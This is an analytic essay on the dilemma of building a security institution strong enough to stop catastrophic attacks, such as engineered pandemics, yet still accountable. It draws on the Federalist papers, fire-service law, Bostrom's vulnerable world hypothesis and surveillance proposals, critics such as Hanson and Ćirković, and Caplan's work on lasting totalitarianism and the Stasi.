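# Can a security guardian be both accountable and strong enough to prevent catastrophe?

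## The dilemma, stated as an argument

States keep police forces, intelligence services and armies partly to stop people who would otherwise do great harm. These organizations can also harm the public they protect, and constitutional writers have argued for centuries about how to make them strong enough for the job without letting them rule everyone else. The problem is more serious now because some technologies, such as engineered pathogens, might one day let a handful of people kill millions. Stopping those people could require an institution that watches very widely and acts very fast, and it is not obvious that anyone could control it.

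In *Federalist 51*, a February 1788 newspaper essay defending the proposed US Constitution, James Madison wrote that the difficulty in designing a government is that it must first be able to control the governed and then be obliged to control itself. He thought elections were the main safeguard, but that experience had shown the need for "auxiliary precautions", chiefly arranging offices so that each can check the others. In *Federalist 41*, he tested any proposed power by asking whether the public good required it and, if it did, how to guard as well as possible against its misuse. He assumed that some useful guarding would be possible.

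On July 4, 1861, with nearly a third of the states in rebellion, Abraham Lincoln asked in his *Message to Congress in Special Session* whether a government must be either "too strong for the liberties of its own people" or too weak to survive. He had already authorized the commanding general to suspend habeas corpus, the right of a prisoner to have a court examine the detention, and the Chief Justice had ruled that only Congress could do that. Lincoln answered that the framers could not have meant a danger to run its course until Congress assembled, especially when the rebels might prevent Congress from assembling at all. He then left any legislation on the matter to Congress.

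### Terms

A *guardian* is an institution that holds power to detect and stop acts that could cause a catastrophe. A *check* is any arrangement that lets someone outside the guardian block, correct, punish or remove it. *Capacity* is what the guardian is able to do, such as how many phones it can listen to or how quickly it can get officers to a door. *Discretion* is what it may do without anyone else's consent. Lincoln's order to the general increased the army's discretion but not its capacity. The army had the same soldiers and cells, but it was now allowed to hold people without going through the courts.

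Guardians go wrong in three ways. A *missed attack* is a failure to stop a real plot. A *false alarm* is action taken in good faith against innocent people. *Abuse* is the use of the guardian's powers for a purpose they were not given for, such as jailing the opposition.

Unless the evidence improves, a guardian can miss fewer attacks only by accepting more false alarms, because acting on weaker suspicion catches more plotters and more innocent people. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper about technologies that could devastate civilization, Nick Bostrom imagines a government that locks up anyone whom unreliable indicators mark as having more than a 1 percent chance of attempting to destroy a city. If the indicators are right on average, people just above that line would include about 99 innocents for every plotter. Bostrom thinks that after the loss of a few great cities, the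 public would probably support a policy with roughly that ratio.

Better detection can reduce both missed attacks and false alarms because it separates plotters from everyone else more accurately. But it does nothing to stop an official who knowingly targets an innocent person, and it gives that official a better tool for abuse.

### Two kinds of strength

"Strong" covers two things in this debate. A guardian can be strong against attackers, meaning that it finds plots and stops them. It can also be strong against its own overseers, meaning that nobody outside can make it stop or answer for what it did. The dilemma arises only if strength against attackers brings strength against overseers along with it. That could happen because the work requires wide discretion. It could also happen through capacity alone, since a service that can read everyone's mail can read the mail of the judges and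 legislators who supervise it. (The political scientist Barry Weingast made the parallel point about property: a state strong enough to protect wealth is strong enough to take it.)

The sociologist Michael Mann (1984), in *The autonomous power of the state*, drew nearly the same distinction for whole states. Mann's "despotic power" is the range of things a ruling elite may do without routine negotiation with groups in society, which is close to discretion. "Infrastructural power" is the ability to reach into society and carry out decisions across the whole territory, which is close to capacity. A Chinese emperor could in principle do anything to anyone, but had trouble getting at people who were far away. A modern democracy can tax income at source and enforce its will almost anywhere within a day, yet its leaders can't simply kill their opponents. Crossing the two dimensions gives four types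 of state:

| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| **Low despotic power** | Feudal (medieval European states) | Bureaucratic (capitalist democracies) |
| **High despotic power** | Imperial (Rome, Assyria) | Authoritarian (Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union) |

In these terms, the dilemma is the claim that no guardian against catastrophe fits in the top right box, even though many ordinary states do.

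Mann offers some evidence that discretion can even reduce a state's capacity. Neither Nazi Germany nor the Soviet Union mobilized its society for the Second World War as fully as Britain did, and Mann suggests that both had probably given up some reach for despotic power. He mentions this only in passing and gives no figures. Mobilization also favors democracies because it depends on millions of people cooperating, so the comparison may not apply to a task like finding six people in a rented laboratory.

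Mann also concedes that the two powers may be linked in practice. The more a state can reach into society, the more binding rules it makes, and the likelier it is to hold despotic power over individuals and marginal groups. On this account, democracies are weak against their dominant groups but strong against individuals. This is a problem for using Mann to dissolve the dilemma, because a guardian deals with individuals and small groups. A later article, *Mann, war, and cyberspace*, finds the relationship ambiguous. Infrastructural power can be used for despotic ends, especially in wartime, but it also gives firms and civic groups ways to contest what the state is doing.

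### A fire service

An institution's discretion can change while its capacity stays the same, as it does in fire services. Under the *Fire and Rescue Services Act 2004*, which applies in England and Wales, an authorized firefighter who reasonably believes that a fire has broken out, or is about to, may do anything they reasonably believe necessary to put it out or prevent it. That includes breaking into a building without the owner's consent. When officers are investigating the cause of a fire, they may not enter by force, and they must give 24 hours' written notice before demanding entry to a home, unless a magistrate issues a warrant. The service has the same staff and equipment in both situations, but less discretion once the emergency is over.

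The U.S. Supreme Court drew a similar line in *Michigan v. Tyler* (1978). After a fire at a furniture store in January 1970, officials kept returning for weeks to look for signs of arson. The Court held that firefighters need no warrant to enter a burning building, or to look for the cause for a reasonable time afterwards. It also accepted the visits the next morning, because smoke and poor visibility had cut the first search short. It found the later visits too detached from the emergency to be made without a warrant, and barred the evidence from them at the owners' retrial.

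Firefighters also answer for what they do during an emergency. At a fire in Basingstoke in March 1990, a station officer ordered the sprinklers off before the brigade had found where the fire was burning, and the building was a total loss. The law of the time gave the senior officer present sole charge of fighting the fire, so command was about as centralized as it could be, but the trial judge still found the order negligent. In *Capital & Counties Plc v Hampshire County Council* (1997), the England and Wales Court of Appeal recorded the resulting damage as about £16 million and dismissed the county's appeal. The rule is fairly lenient. As *No duty owed to owner by attending and fighting fire* (O'Hanlon, 1997) summarizes it, a brigade owes the owner no duty of care merely because it attends and fights the fire, but it is liable if its own negligence creates a danger that causes extra damage,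 unless it can show that the damage would have happened anyway.

Publicity checks an organization only when somebody with the power to correct or punish it uses the information. England also has a fire inspectorate, HMICFRS, which inspects all 44 services and publishes their grades. Its *State of Fire and Rescue* (2025) covers the third round of inspections, in which about 27 percent of grades were "requires improvement" or "inadequate". The inspectorate cannot enforce its recommendations, and the chief inspector complains that services don't always act on them.

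The fire service shows that a guardian can be fast and centralized and still answer to outsiders, so strength against attackers need not bring strength against overseers. But a fire service rarely works in secret. Neighbors see the smoke and the broken door, and a court can reconstruct events almost minute by minute. A county can also pay for a burned office block, which nobody could do for a burned city, and a fire service has little equipment it could use to intimidate judges. The example therefore leaves open whether strength against attackers brings strength against overseers when a guardian's targets hide and its methods stop working once people know about them.

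### The argument

The dilemma has four premises.

1. Some technology will let a few people whom no punishment can deter cause a catastrophe.
2. Only a guardian that is fast, secret and centralized can stop them reliably.
3. Speed, secrecy and centralization defeat checks.
4. The people who control an unchecked guardian are likely to abuse it, perhaps catastrophically.

It follows that no guardian able to stop the attackers is safe. Such a guardian will be fast, secret and centralized, so it will be unchecked and therefore dangerous.

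This conclusion doesn't logically depend on the premise about technology. If reliable guardians are unsafe, they are unsafe whatever people invent, but a society that faces no threat of catastrophe can do without one. The premise about technology rules out that option. It is a version of Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, that continued technological progress will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless policing and global governance become far stronger. Ordinary policing relies heavily on deterrence, because punishing offenders discourages most other people. Punishment doesn't deter someone willing to die in the attack, so the guardian has to stop them before they act.

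The premise that only a fast, secret and centralized guardian can prevent catastrophe has an old precedent. In *The Federalist 70*, published in March 1788, Alexander Hamilton argued for a single president over an executive council because "decision, activity, secrecy, dispatch" belong to one person's proceedings far more than to a group's, and diminish as the number grows. Applied to a guardian, the argument is roughly that speed matters because an attack may come soon after the first sign of it, and secrecy matters because plotters will avoid doing what they know the guardian looks for. Centralization matters because the signs of a plot may be scattered across a bank, a laboratory supplier and a border post, so somebody has to be able to put them together and give an order.

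How strong a guardian must be to prevent catastrophe "reliably" depends on how many people would try to cause one. Suppose a hundred independent plots arise over some period, any one of which would be catastrophic if it succeeded. A guardian that stops each plot with 99 percent probability has only about a 37 percent chance of stopping them all. At 99.9 percent, the chance is about 90 percent. If there are only three plots, the 99 percent guardian has about a 97 percent chance of stopping them all. A critic who thinks very few people would make the attempt can therefore accept a much weaker institution.

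The premise that these features defeat checks combines three claims. A guardian that must act within minutes cannot wait for a judge's approval. Outsiders cannot punish actions they never find out about. Where one person gives all the orders, no colleague has independent authority to refuse.

Hamilton would have disputed the claim about centralization. Much of *The Federalist 70*, his defense of energetic government, concerns blame. When several people share power, he wrote, each can blame the others, and the public cannot tell whom to remove. New York's governor, for example, shared the power of appointment with a council, and after some scandalous appointments each blamed the other. Hamilton argued that a single officeholder is more closely watched and more readily suspected. This seems right, so centralization by itself may help overseers, but only if people can see what the officeholder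 does. Hamilton listed secrecy among the advantages of a single executive and watchfulness among its safeguards, but he never explained how the public could watch an officeholder who acts in secret.

The argument also holds only if the premise about what the guardian needs and the premise about what defeats checks refer to the same speed, secrecy and centralization, and they may not. Catching plotters requires keeping secrets from them, but a judge or committee sworn to silence could know those secrets and review the guardian's work. Likewise, one person can command an operation without being the only one who holds its records. And a guardian that needs to act within a day may have time to phone a magistrate. Someone defending the dilemma has to show that these differences disappear in practice, for instance because every extra person who knows a secret may leak it.

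The premise about abuse rests on ordinary observation of people in office. "If men were angels, no government would be necessary," Madison wrote, and if angels governed, no controls on government would be necessary either. The premise does not require present officials to be wicked. Bostrom, who is sympathetic to much stronger surveillance, warns that building a system for "turnkey totalitarianism" creates a risk even if nobody intends to use it that way, because the system will outlast the people who built it. The dilemma also depends on the words "perhaps catastrophically," because if the worst abuse were some embarrassing wiretaps, almost everyone would accept it to avoid losing a city.

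### Three ways out

One can deny that such a guardian is necessary. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, an early reply to Bostrom, Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making mass destruction so easy and warns against relying too heavily on governance. One can also accept the danger but look for narrower protections. Bostrom lists several for biology, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that not everyone can buy a synthesis machine. Such measures restrict a material or a tool and leave most people unwatched. Bostrom objects that they cover only some of the possible dangers, perhaps only for a while.

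One can deny that checks weaken the guardian, or at least that they must weaken it much. The fire service and Mann's wartime Britain both support this view, as does the difference between keeping secrets from plotters and keeping them from judges. Bostrom sketches a technical version called structured transparency, in which a surveillance system runs only if several independent parties permit it, and each official sees only the information the task requires. Bostrom thinks there may be no fundamental barrier to building such a system, but leaves open how likely anyone is to build one in practice.

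One can also accept the dilemma and choose which risk to run. The guardian is then worth having if it reduces the expected loss from attacks by more than it increases the expected loss from abuse. In an invented example, a guardian cuts the chance of a catastrophic attack over a century from 10 percent to 2 percent and raises the chance of a lasting tyranny from 5 percent to 10 percent. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the guardian is worth having, because it removes 8 percentage points of risk and adds 5, but if the tyranny would be twice as bad, it is not, because those 5 points then count as 10.

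Nobody knows the real figures, and the starting risk of tyranny is especially easy to get wrong. Bostrom points out that a society that refuses to build a guardian in calm times may build a worse one in a panic after the first attack. In that case the starting risk is higher than 5 percent, and the careful guardian might even reduce it. Bostrom adds that some increase in the risk of tyranny could still be worth accepting for security against attack. Someone who thinks tyranny would last for generations can agree with all four premises and still reject the guardian.

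## The vulnerable world hypothesis and the case for a very strong guardian

Bostrom's 2019 paper is still the fullest case for a very strong guardian. He argues that technology could give a few people who can't be deterred the means to devastate civilization, and that only a kind of policing no state has yet attempted would reliably stop them.

### The hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. So far the balls have been white (beneficial) or some shade of gray. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. If people keep inventing, they will eventually draw it, and devastation will then be extremely likely unless the world has moved far enough out of what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition."

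That condition is roughly the world as it is now, and it has three features:

1. States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to commit illegal acts, even acts that more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes.
2. The world has limited capacity for global governance. No mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, especially when vital national security interests are at stake.
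3. Motives are diverse. Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few actors, the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Devastation means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. Fifteen percent of today's 8 billion people is 1.2 billion, more than double the share of humanity killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. Bostrom set the threshold below extinction because he wanted to know when the harm would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies. He thinks it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but that it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

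### Easy nukes

In September 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction while on a walk. Building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb had required only a battery, a piece of metal and some glass.

Secrecy would probably not have lasted. Szilard couldn't have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. A government that banned nuclear physics couldn't have explained the ban either, and some of the students it expelled would have guessed the reason. Foreign scientists would have made the discovery anyway. Controlling materials would have failed because glass, metal and batteries are everywhere. Deterrence would have worked on most people, but not on everyone moved by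 hatred, delusion, revenge or a wish to see what would happen. In the version that Bostrom calls optimistic, such people destroy many cities, and governments resort to paid informants, frequent raids and on-the-spot executions for possessing banned materials.

In a 1974 book by the writer John McPhee, the American weapons designer Ted Taylor said that there was a very simple way to make a bomb, but refused to describe it. The physicist Michael Nielsen recounts in *Which Future?* (2026) that the remark prompted at least two people to work out plausible designs. The episode supports the thought experiment's point about secrecy but not its point about materials, because a design is little use without fissile material, which the nuclear powers control fairly well. The thought experiment removes the one control that has worked, so its relevance depends heavily on whether some future weapon will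 really need no scarce ingredient.

Bostrom calls this kind of danger a Type-1 vulnerability, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, the apocalyptic residual is extremely likely to cause devastation. A technology that does more damage per use can be harder to use and still create this vulnerability. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities might well survive. If the same five could use that year to make a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, he expects civilization would probably last only a few years.

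He also describes dangers that come from powerful states, such as a technology that rewards whoever strikes first. Watching citizens more closely does little to reduce these dangers and might increase them, because the bloodiest wars have depended on modern states' power to tax, conscript and spread propaganda. The case for a guardian that watches individuals therefore rests mainly on Type-1 vulnerabilities.

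### The High-tech Panopticon

To stop a Type-1 attack, a state would have to intercept anyone who began preparing one. Bostrom illustrates this with a system he calls the High-tech Panopticon, with deliberately Orwellian names for its parts. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI software interprets the video and audio in real time, including what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a "freedom officer," who can question the wearer or send an inspector, a drone or a police unit. People may remove the tag only in places that have enough sensors of their own. The software blurs intimate body parts, and both AI and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse.

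This guardian is fast and reaches everywhere, but it isn't secret, because everybody knows about the tag. The officials might need to hide what the software looks for, but Bostrom's example supports speed and reach much more than secrecy.

Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 percent of world GDP if the price fell to about US$140 per person per year. For 8 billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. Costs have been moving in that direction. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a paper on how AI enables authoritarian rule, describes a dramatic reduction in the cost and labor of large-scale surveillance.

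Even so, the cost of labor could easily exceed the Panopticon's budget, and it depends heavily on how often the software raises an alert. Suppose each tag raises one alert a year and an officer spends ten minutes on it. If each officer works 1,800 hours a year, the system would need about 740,000 officers. With one alert per tag per day, it would need 270 million.

Bostrom argues that such a system might have to exist before the danger does. Building it would take many years, and winning political support would take more time. But a laboratory could publish a result one week, and a blogger could explain the next week how anyone might use it for mass destruction, which could leave hours or days to act. One option is to build the system in advance and leave it mostly switched off, although he accepts that this risks "turnkey totalitarianism". He also doubts that countries would cooperate in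 time, because the superpowers never removed the threat they lived under throughout the Cold War, even though both accepted that it was real.

Bostrom and Nielsen disagree about when to act. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), Nielsen treats the Panopticon as an extreme measure, best considered if the hypothesis is very likely to be true and a catastrophic technology is imminent. If Bostrom is right about timing, that is too late to start. But the designers of a system built early don't know what they are looking for. Once the blogger's post appeared, officials would still have to work out what the preparations look like and how they differ from ordinary laboratory work. Bostrom concedes that feasibility depends on how long an attack takes, how visible the preparations are and whether anyone can tell them apart from innocent behavior.

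The guardian would also have to be global. If one release of a pathogen could kill billions, Bostrom writes, it would be unacceptable for even a single state to lack the necessary controls, even if its constitution guaranteed privacy. The hypothesis is consistent with a dominant superpower imposing these controls on everyone else, in which case most of the people under the guardian would have no vote in the country that ran it.

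Bostrom concludes only that the hypothesis gives a *pro tanto* reason for stronger surveillance, which other reasons might outweigh. He does not conclude that anyone should build this. The strength of the reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. It also supports only the ability to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, so it does not support using the system against dissidents or tax evaders.

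It may be hard to keep the system within that limit. Bostrom suggests that at $140 per person the Panopticon would plausibly pay for itself through regular law enforcement, because it could nearly eliminate many forms of crime. A government that bought it for that reason would use it against far more than the acts his argument covers.

### How accurate it would have to be

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. He cites no evidence for the figure, but it gives a starting point. One in a million is 8,000 people worldwide. If each of them makes one attempt, holding the expected number of successes to one means stopping 7,999 out of 8,000, or about 99.99 percent. If the attempts are independent, the odds look like this:

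| Attempts stopped | Expected successes | Chance that none succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 80 | Practically zero |
| 99.9% | 8 | 0.03% |
| 99.99% | 0.8 | 45% |
| 99.999% | 0.08 | 92% |

Even if a guardian stops 99.99 percent of attacks, at least one is more likely than not to succeed given enough attempts. Civilization could survive the loss of one city, but that rate is not enough if a single successful attack releases a pathogen that kills billions.

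A less reliable guardian looks better if nobody knows how many successful attacks civilization could survive. Bostrom suggests spreading the probability fairly evenly across orders of magnitude. Suppose the number of successful attacks needed to devastate civilization is equally likely to lie between 1 and 10, 10 and 100, 100 and 1,000, or 1,000 and 10,000. If 8,000 attacks would succeed without a guardian, the chance of devastation without one is about 98 percent. Stopping 90 percent of them reduces it to 73 percent, stopping 99 percent reduces it to 48 percent, and stopping 99.9 percent reduces it to 23 percent. On these assumptions, going from no guardian to one that stops 90 percent reduces the risk as much as going from 99 to 99.9 percent, and stopping 90 percent probably doesn't require everyone to wear a camera.

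False alarms are the other problem. A detector that wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand would flag about 8 million innocent people in a population of 8 billion, or 1,000 for every plotter. Bostrom thinks a frightened public would accept a hundred or so innocents per plotter. To meet that ratio, the detector could flag only one innocent person in 10,000, and a state that jailed everyone it flagged would still jail 800,000 innocent people. These figures assume that everyone is judged once. A system that judged everyone afresh each day would wrongly flag many more people, unless it kept flagging the same ones.

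On a smaller scale, European Union authorities automatically compare air passengers' booking records with databases and preset criteria to find possible terrorists and other serious offenders. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) points out that even a system with a very low false positive rate will flag far more innocent passengers than terrorists.

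The guardian could test the people it flags a second time before jailing anyone. If the second test also wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand, it would cut the 8 million to 8,000, or one innocent person per plotter, provided that its mistakes were independent of those of the first test. They might not be, since both tests could flag an innocent microbiologist who works alone at night. Every extra test also clears some real plotters, and a guardian that must stop 99.99 percent of them can miss only one in 10,000 across all its tests.

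A smaller residual makes interception easier, so a society has less need for mass screening, but it also makes screening work less well. If only 80 people in the world would make the attempt, a guardian that stops 99 percent of them keeps the expected number of successes below one. But the detector that flags one innocent person in a thousand would flag 100,000 innocent people for every plotter.

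### Is mass destruction getting easier?

None of this matters much if small groups are not becoming more dangerous. Hanson writes that he has not yet seen a data series showing that they are, whether through guns, germs, computer hacking or the other usual suspects. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who said in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people than someone could 2,000 years ago. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, who plotted an index of weapon lethality in 2018. The index rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but per dollar, nuclear weapons scored the same as the AK-47. The heavier weapons also needed large support teams, so Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

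This is good evidence against a steady slide into danger, but weaker evidence against a sudden jump. Nielsen gives the example of Admiral William Leahy, the American military's chief of staff at the end of the Second World War. Leahy had taught physics and chemistry, but he predicted, "as an expert in explosives," that the atomic bomb would never go off. Extrapolating from a chart of conventional explosives would have led to the same mistake.

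Hanson's other objection is harder to answer. He worries that extreme and unlikely scenarios make a poor guide to policy, because for any such scenario that calls for more governance, someone can propose another that calls for less. He also thinks that existing institutions handle these scenarios especially badly, citing policymakers' response to extreme predictions about nanotechnology. The best reply is probably that ignoring unlikely disasters also has consequences, though this doesn't settle how to compare a possible plague with a possible world tyranny.

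Nielsen calls the optimistic position the Friendly World Hypothesis. One rough version is that people are extremely unlikely ever to gain capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if the world stays semi-anarchic. A range of positions lies between this and Bostrom's hypothesis, so the two are not exact negations. Nielsen implicitly held the friendly view for most of his life, but the science and technology of the past hundred years have led him to suspect that it is wrong.

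To show that people could live in a vulnerable world without knowing it, Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Fire is unknown there because carbon dioxide normally smothers it. But burning magnesium is hot enough to break down carbon dioxide and release oxygen, so an intense spark and a little oxygen might set the whole landscape alight. The inhabitants would find this absurd until they understood the chemistry, and then starting the fire would be easy. Nielsen admits that he hasn't done the detailed calculations. Even if the chemistry works, the example shows only that past safety is weak evidence about what a deliberate search will find. It gives no reason to think that Earth has an equivalent.

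In *Which Future?*, Nielsen argues that it is better to ask how vulnerable the world is than whether it is. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but couldn't threaten human survival. By 1960 they plausibly could, at huge expense. By 2026, he writes, bioengineering had put world-changing destruction plausibly within reach of smaller actors at much lower cost. This is the most direct recent answer to Hanson, but it is a judgment, not the data series Hanson asked for. Nielsen cites a finding by Kevin Esvelt's group that a few hundred dollars could retrain an open language model to give far more help with pandemic agents. He also reports that experts disagree sharply about how soon AI will be able to design viruses from scratch. In an earlier talk, *ASI existential risk* (2025), Nielsen argued that the main danger of superintelligent AI is its raw power and the lower barriers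 to making dangerous technologies, rather than the AI itself going rogue.

An optimist can also say that technology supplies defenses as well as weapons, so faster progress would leave people exposed for less time. That seems right for dangers that build up over years, but it is less reassuring if a weapon takes a week to use and the defense takes ten years to develop. By definition, the defenses available at the time fail to contain a Type-1 vulnerability, so pointing to vaccines or masks doesn't refute the vulnerable world argument, although it may show that such vulnerabilities are rare.

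The astronomer Milan Ćirković thinks that Bostrom gives up too early on steering technology itself. His *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* proposes mapping the space of possible technologies, so that people can find the black balls and leave them in the urn. He compares this to a good mechanic working from a mental map of the car, without needing to watch every part. But a reliable map would bring back Szilard's problem, because it would be just as useful to someone looking for a catastrophic technology. It would have to be kept secret, and the people keeping it would then be another guardian.

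### How many people would do it?

Bostrom argues that there is an apocalyptic residual because people vary so much that, for almost any act, however cruel or self-defeating, some small fraction would choose it. After one attack had made the idea famous, more people might. A skeptic can reply that people who want to carry out such an attack may not be able to. Many violent groups have political aims, and governments can sometimes bargain with them. People who want destruction for its own sake are rarer and may be less competent. This reply is strong while weapons are hard to make, but the thought experiment assumes a weapon so easy to make that competence no longer matters.

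In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, the physician John Sotos (2017) models ability and willingness separately. *E* is the number of people or groups able to end civilization, and *P* is each one's chance of doing so in a given year, whether from malice, folly or accident. If they act independently and the first attempt always works, the chance that civilization survives *y* years is (1 − *P*)<sup>*Ey*</sup>. The median survival time is then about 0.7/(*EP*) years, and the average lifetime of such civilizations is less than 1/(*EP*) years.

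As a stand-in for *E*, Sotos counted about 180,000 people who had published at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. An earlier model that he cites put *P*, the yearly chance that any one person makes an attempt, at one in ten million. Those numbers give civilization an even chance of ending within about 39 years. If *P* is one in a billion, the figure is about 3,900 years. Nobody has measured *P*, so we can't tell which figure is closer. In the model, a guardian that stops 99 percent of attempts has the same effect as making everyone a hundred times less likely to try. The assumption that every unhindered attempt succeeds is very pessimistic. But the model also treats everyone as equally willing, which is the most favorable case, because a single capable person who was certain to act would end civilization at once.

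Ćirković objects that the residual is not a fixed group. He proposes that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of it. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who watches Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. A surveillance system that drifts toward totalitarianism could therefore create more of the people it exists to stop, which would seem to justify more surveillance. He wants governments to work on deradicalization and on limiting totalitarian movements.

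The mechanism is believable, but the main illustration is a novel, and Ćirković doesn't estimate the size of the effect. That effect would have to be very large to make the guardian useless. A guardian that stops 99 percent of attempts would have to multiply the number of attackers by more than a hundred before more attacks succeeded than without it. If it stops 90 percent, the number would have to grow more than tenfold.

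Bostrom estimates that halving the residual would cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows within several orders of magnitude how many attackers it would take to devastate civilization. This weakens the case for relying on deradicalization, but it also means a guardian that doubled the residual would add only modest risk. These comparisons assume that the new attackers face the same guardian as the old ones, but people it radicalizes in countries it doesn't reach, or among its own officers, may face much less resistance.

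## When the guardian is the catastrophe

The case for a very strong guardian rests on the risk of attacks that could kill a billion people or more. Most abuses of power do far less harm. A disciplinary board can deal with a police officer who looks up a former partner in an official database, for example. Political repression is far worse, because the people who control the guardian use it against opponents, journalists and judges, who are best placed to stop them. Even so, many countries have recovered from repression. The abuse that might do as much harm as a catastrophic attack is permanent *capture*, in which a person or faction takes over the guardian, uses it to rule, and can never be removed.

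In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan puts civilian deaths at about 20 million under the Soviets, 25 million under the Nazis and 65 million under Mao. Historians dispute some of these figures, which add up to 110 million. That is less than a tenth of the 1.2 billion deaths that would count as devastation in Bostrom's sense today. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodia's people in three years, and a world regime that killed the same share would kill about 2 billion, but no other totalitarian government came close to that rate.

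On deaths alone, then, capture looks less bad than the attack. The argument that capture could be as bad or worse depends mostly on how long it lasts. A civilization can rebuild after losing 15 percent of its people, but a regime that never falls harms every later generation. Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction.

A captured guardian might also do its original job badly. People in totalitarian states are afraid to report bad news because warning of disaster sounds like dissent, and Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. But Stalin also got nuclear weapons very quickly by putting them ahead of everything else. Caplan concludes that such regimes are worse at foreseeing disasters but in some ways better at handling the ones they take seriously. A captured guardian might therefore keep hunting the plotters it already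 knew about and miss a new kind of plot.

### Why past tyrannies ended

The Nazis lost power only because other countries defeated them. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and in Caplan's account their successors gave up totalitarian rule. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave laborers, Deng Xiaoping privatized farming in all but name, and Gorbachev's moderate reforms escalated until the Soviet Union fell apart. Caplan argues that senior officials lost faith in their own system because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. Economic failure is a weaker explanation, because the Soviet and Chinese regimes were very secure while they were starving millions of people. A regime can seal its borders to prevent comparisons with freer countries, but then it can't borrow ideas, and it falls behind rivals who may eventually overthrow it.

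If this is right, a regime can rule permanently only if it has no outside rivals, risky successions or hidden opponents inside the ruling party. A world government would have no rivals, so it could stagnate safely, and its officials would have no better country to compare it with. Life-extension drugs could keep a dictator like Stalin in charge indefinitely. Brain scans or genetic screening might keep secret skeptics out of high office.

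Caplan thinks ordinary surveillance would not make such a regime last longer, because the later Soviet leaders kept the public afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, and cameras don't reveal what a loyal-seeming official privately thinks. This is a good reason to doubt that the High-tech Panopticon would by itself lead to permanent tyranny. But officials would presumably wear the tags too, so a future Gorbachev could still keep quiet for years but would find it much harder to gather allies while a machine listened to every conversation.

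Bostrom accepts that world government is dangerous because it would be a "single point of failure". If a pernicious ideology or special interest captured it, the regime might never allow the experiments that could show people a better way. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* points out that nobody could escape by moving abroad.

Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government will arise within a thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. His estimate drops to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and rises to 25 percent if it falls to one. He admits that these are guesses, but the 250-fold gap shows how much he thinks the risk depends on outside rivals. The journalist Robert Wright had asked whether people would rather lose sovereignty over their freezers, by letting international inspectors search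 them for anthrax, or over their lives. Caplan called this best-case thinking. Still, inspectors who can search freezers fall far short of a world government, and countries would keep their own armies. Bostrom's guardian, which must be able to override any state that refuses to cooperate, is closer to what Caplan fears.

*Stable totalitarianism*, an overview for people choosing careers, ranks the problem somewhat below the most urgent ones because the path to it has several unlikely steps. A regime would have to dominate a large part of the world and then end both foreign competition and resistance at home. This reasoning is less reassuring if the world has already built a global guardian, because whoever captured it would have a head start on every step.

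### The Stasi and COINTELPRO

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989 for a population of 16.4 million, or one for every 180 people. It also had between 170,000 and 190,000 informants. From the 1970s it increasingly replaced open arrests with what it called *Zersetzung*, or "decomposition", in which officers secretly wrecked a person's career, friendships or marriage, and many victims did not know who was responsible.

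The Stasi answered only to the ruling party and called itself the party's "shield and sword". Judges followed the party line. Erich Mielke, who ran the Stasi for 32 years, first addressed the parliament on November 13, 1989, four days after the Berlin Wall opened.

By then the system was collapsing. Hungary had opened its border with Austria, and tens of thousands of East Germans had left through it. On October 9, about 70,000 people marched in Leipzig, and the security forces didn't shoot. Soviet troops stayed in their barracks. In December, protesters began occupying Stasi offices, partly to stop officers from destroying files, and on January 15, 1990, they entered the Berlin headquarters. Knowing how unhappy people were didn't save the Stasi. Its end fits Caplan's account, since East Germans could watch West German television and a reformer had taken over in Moscow.

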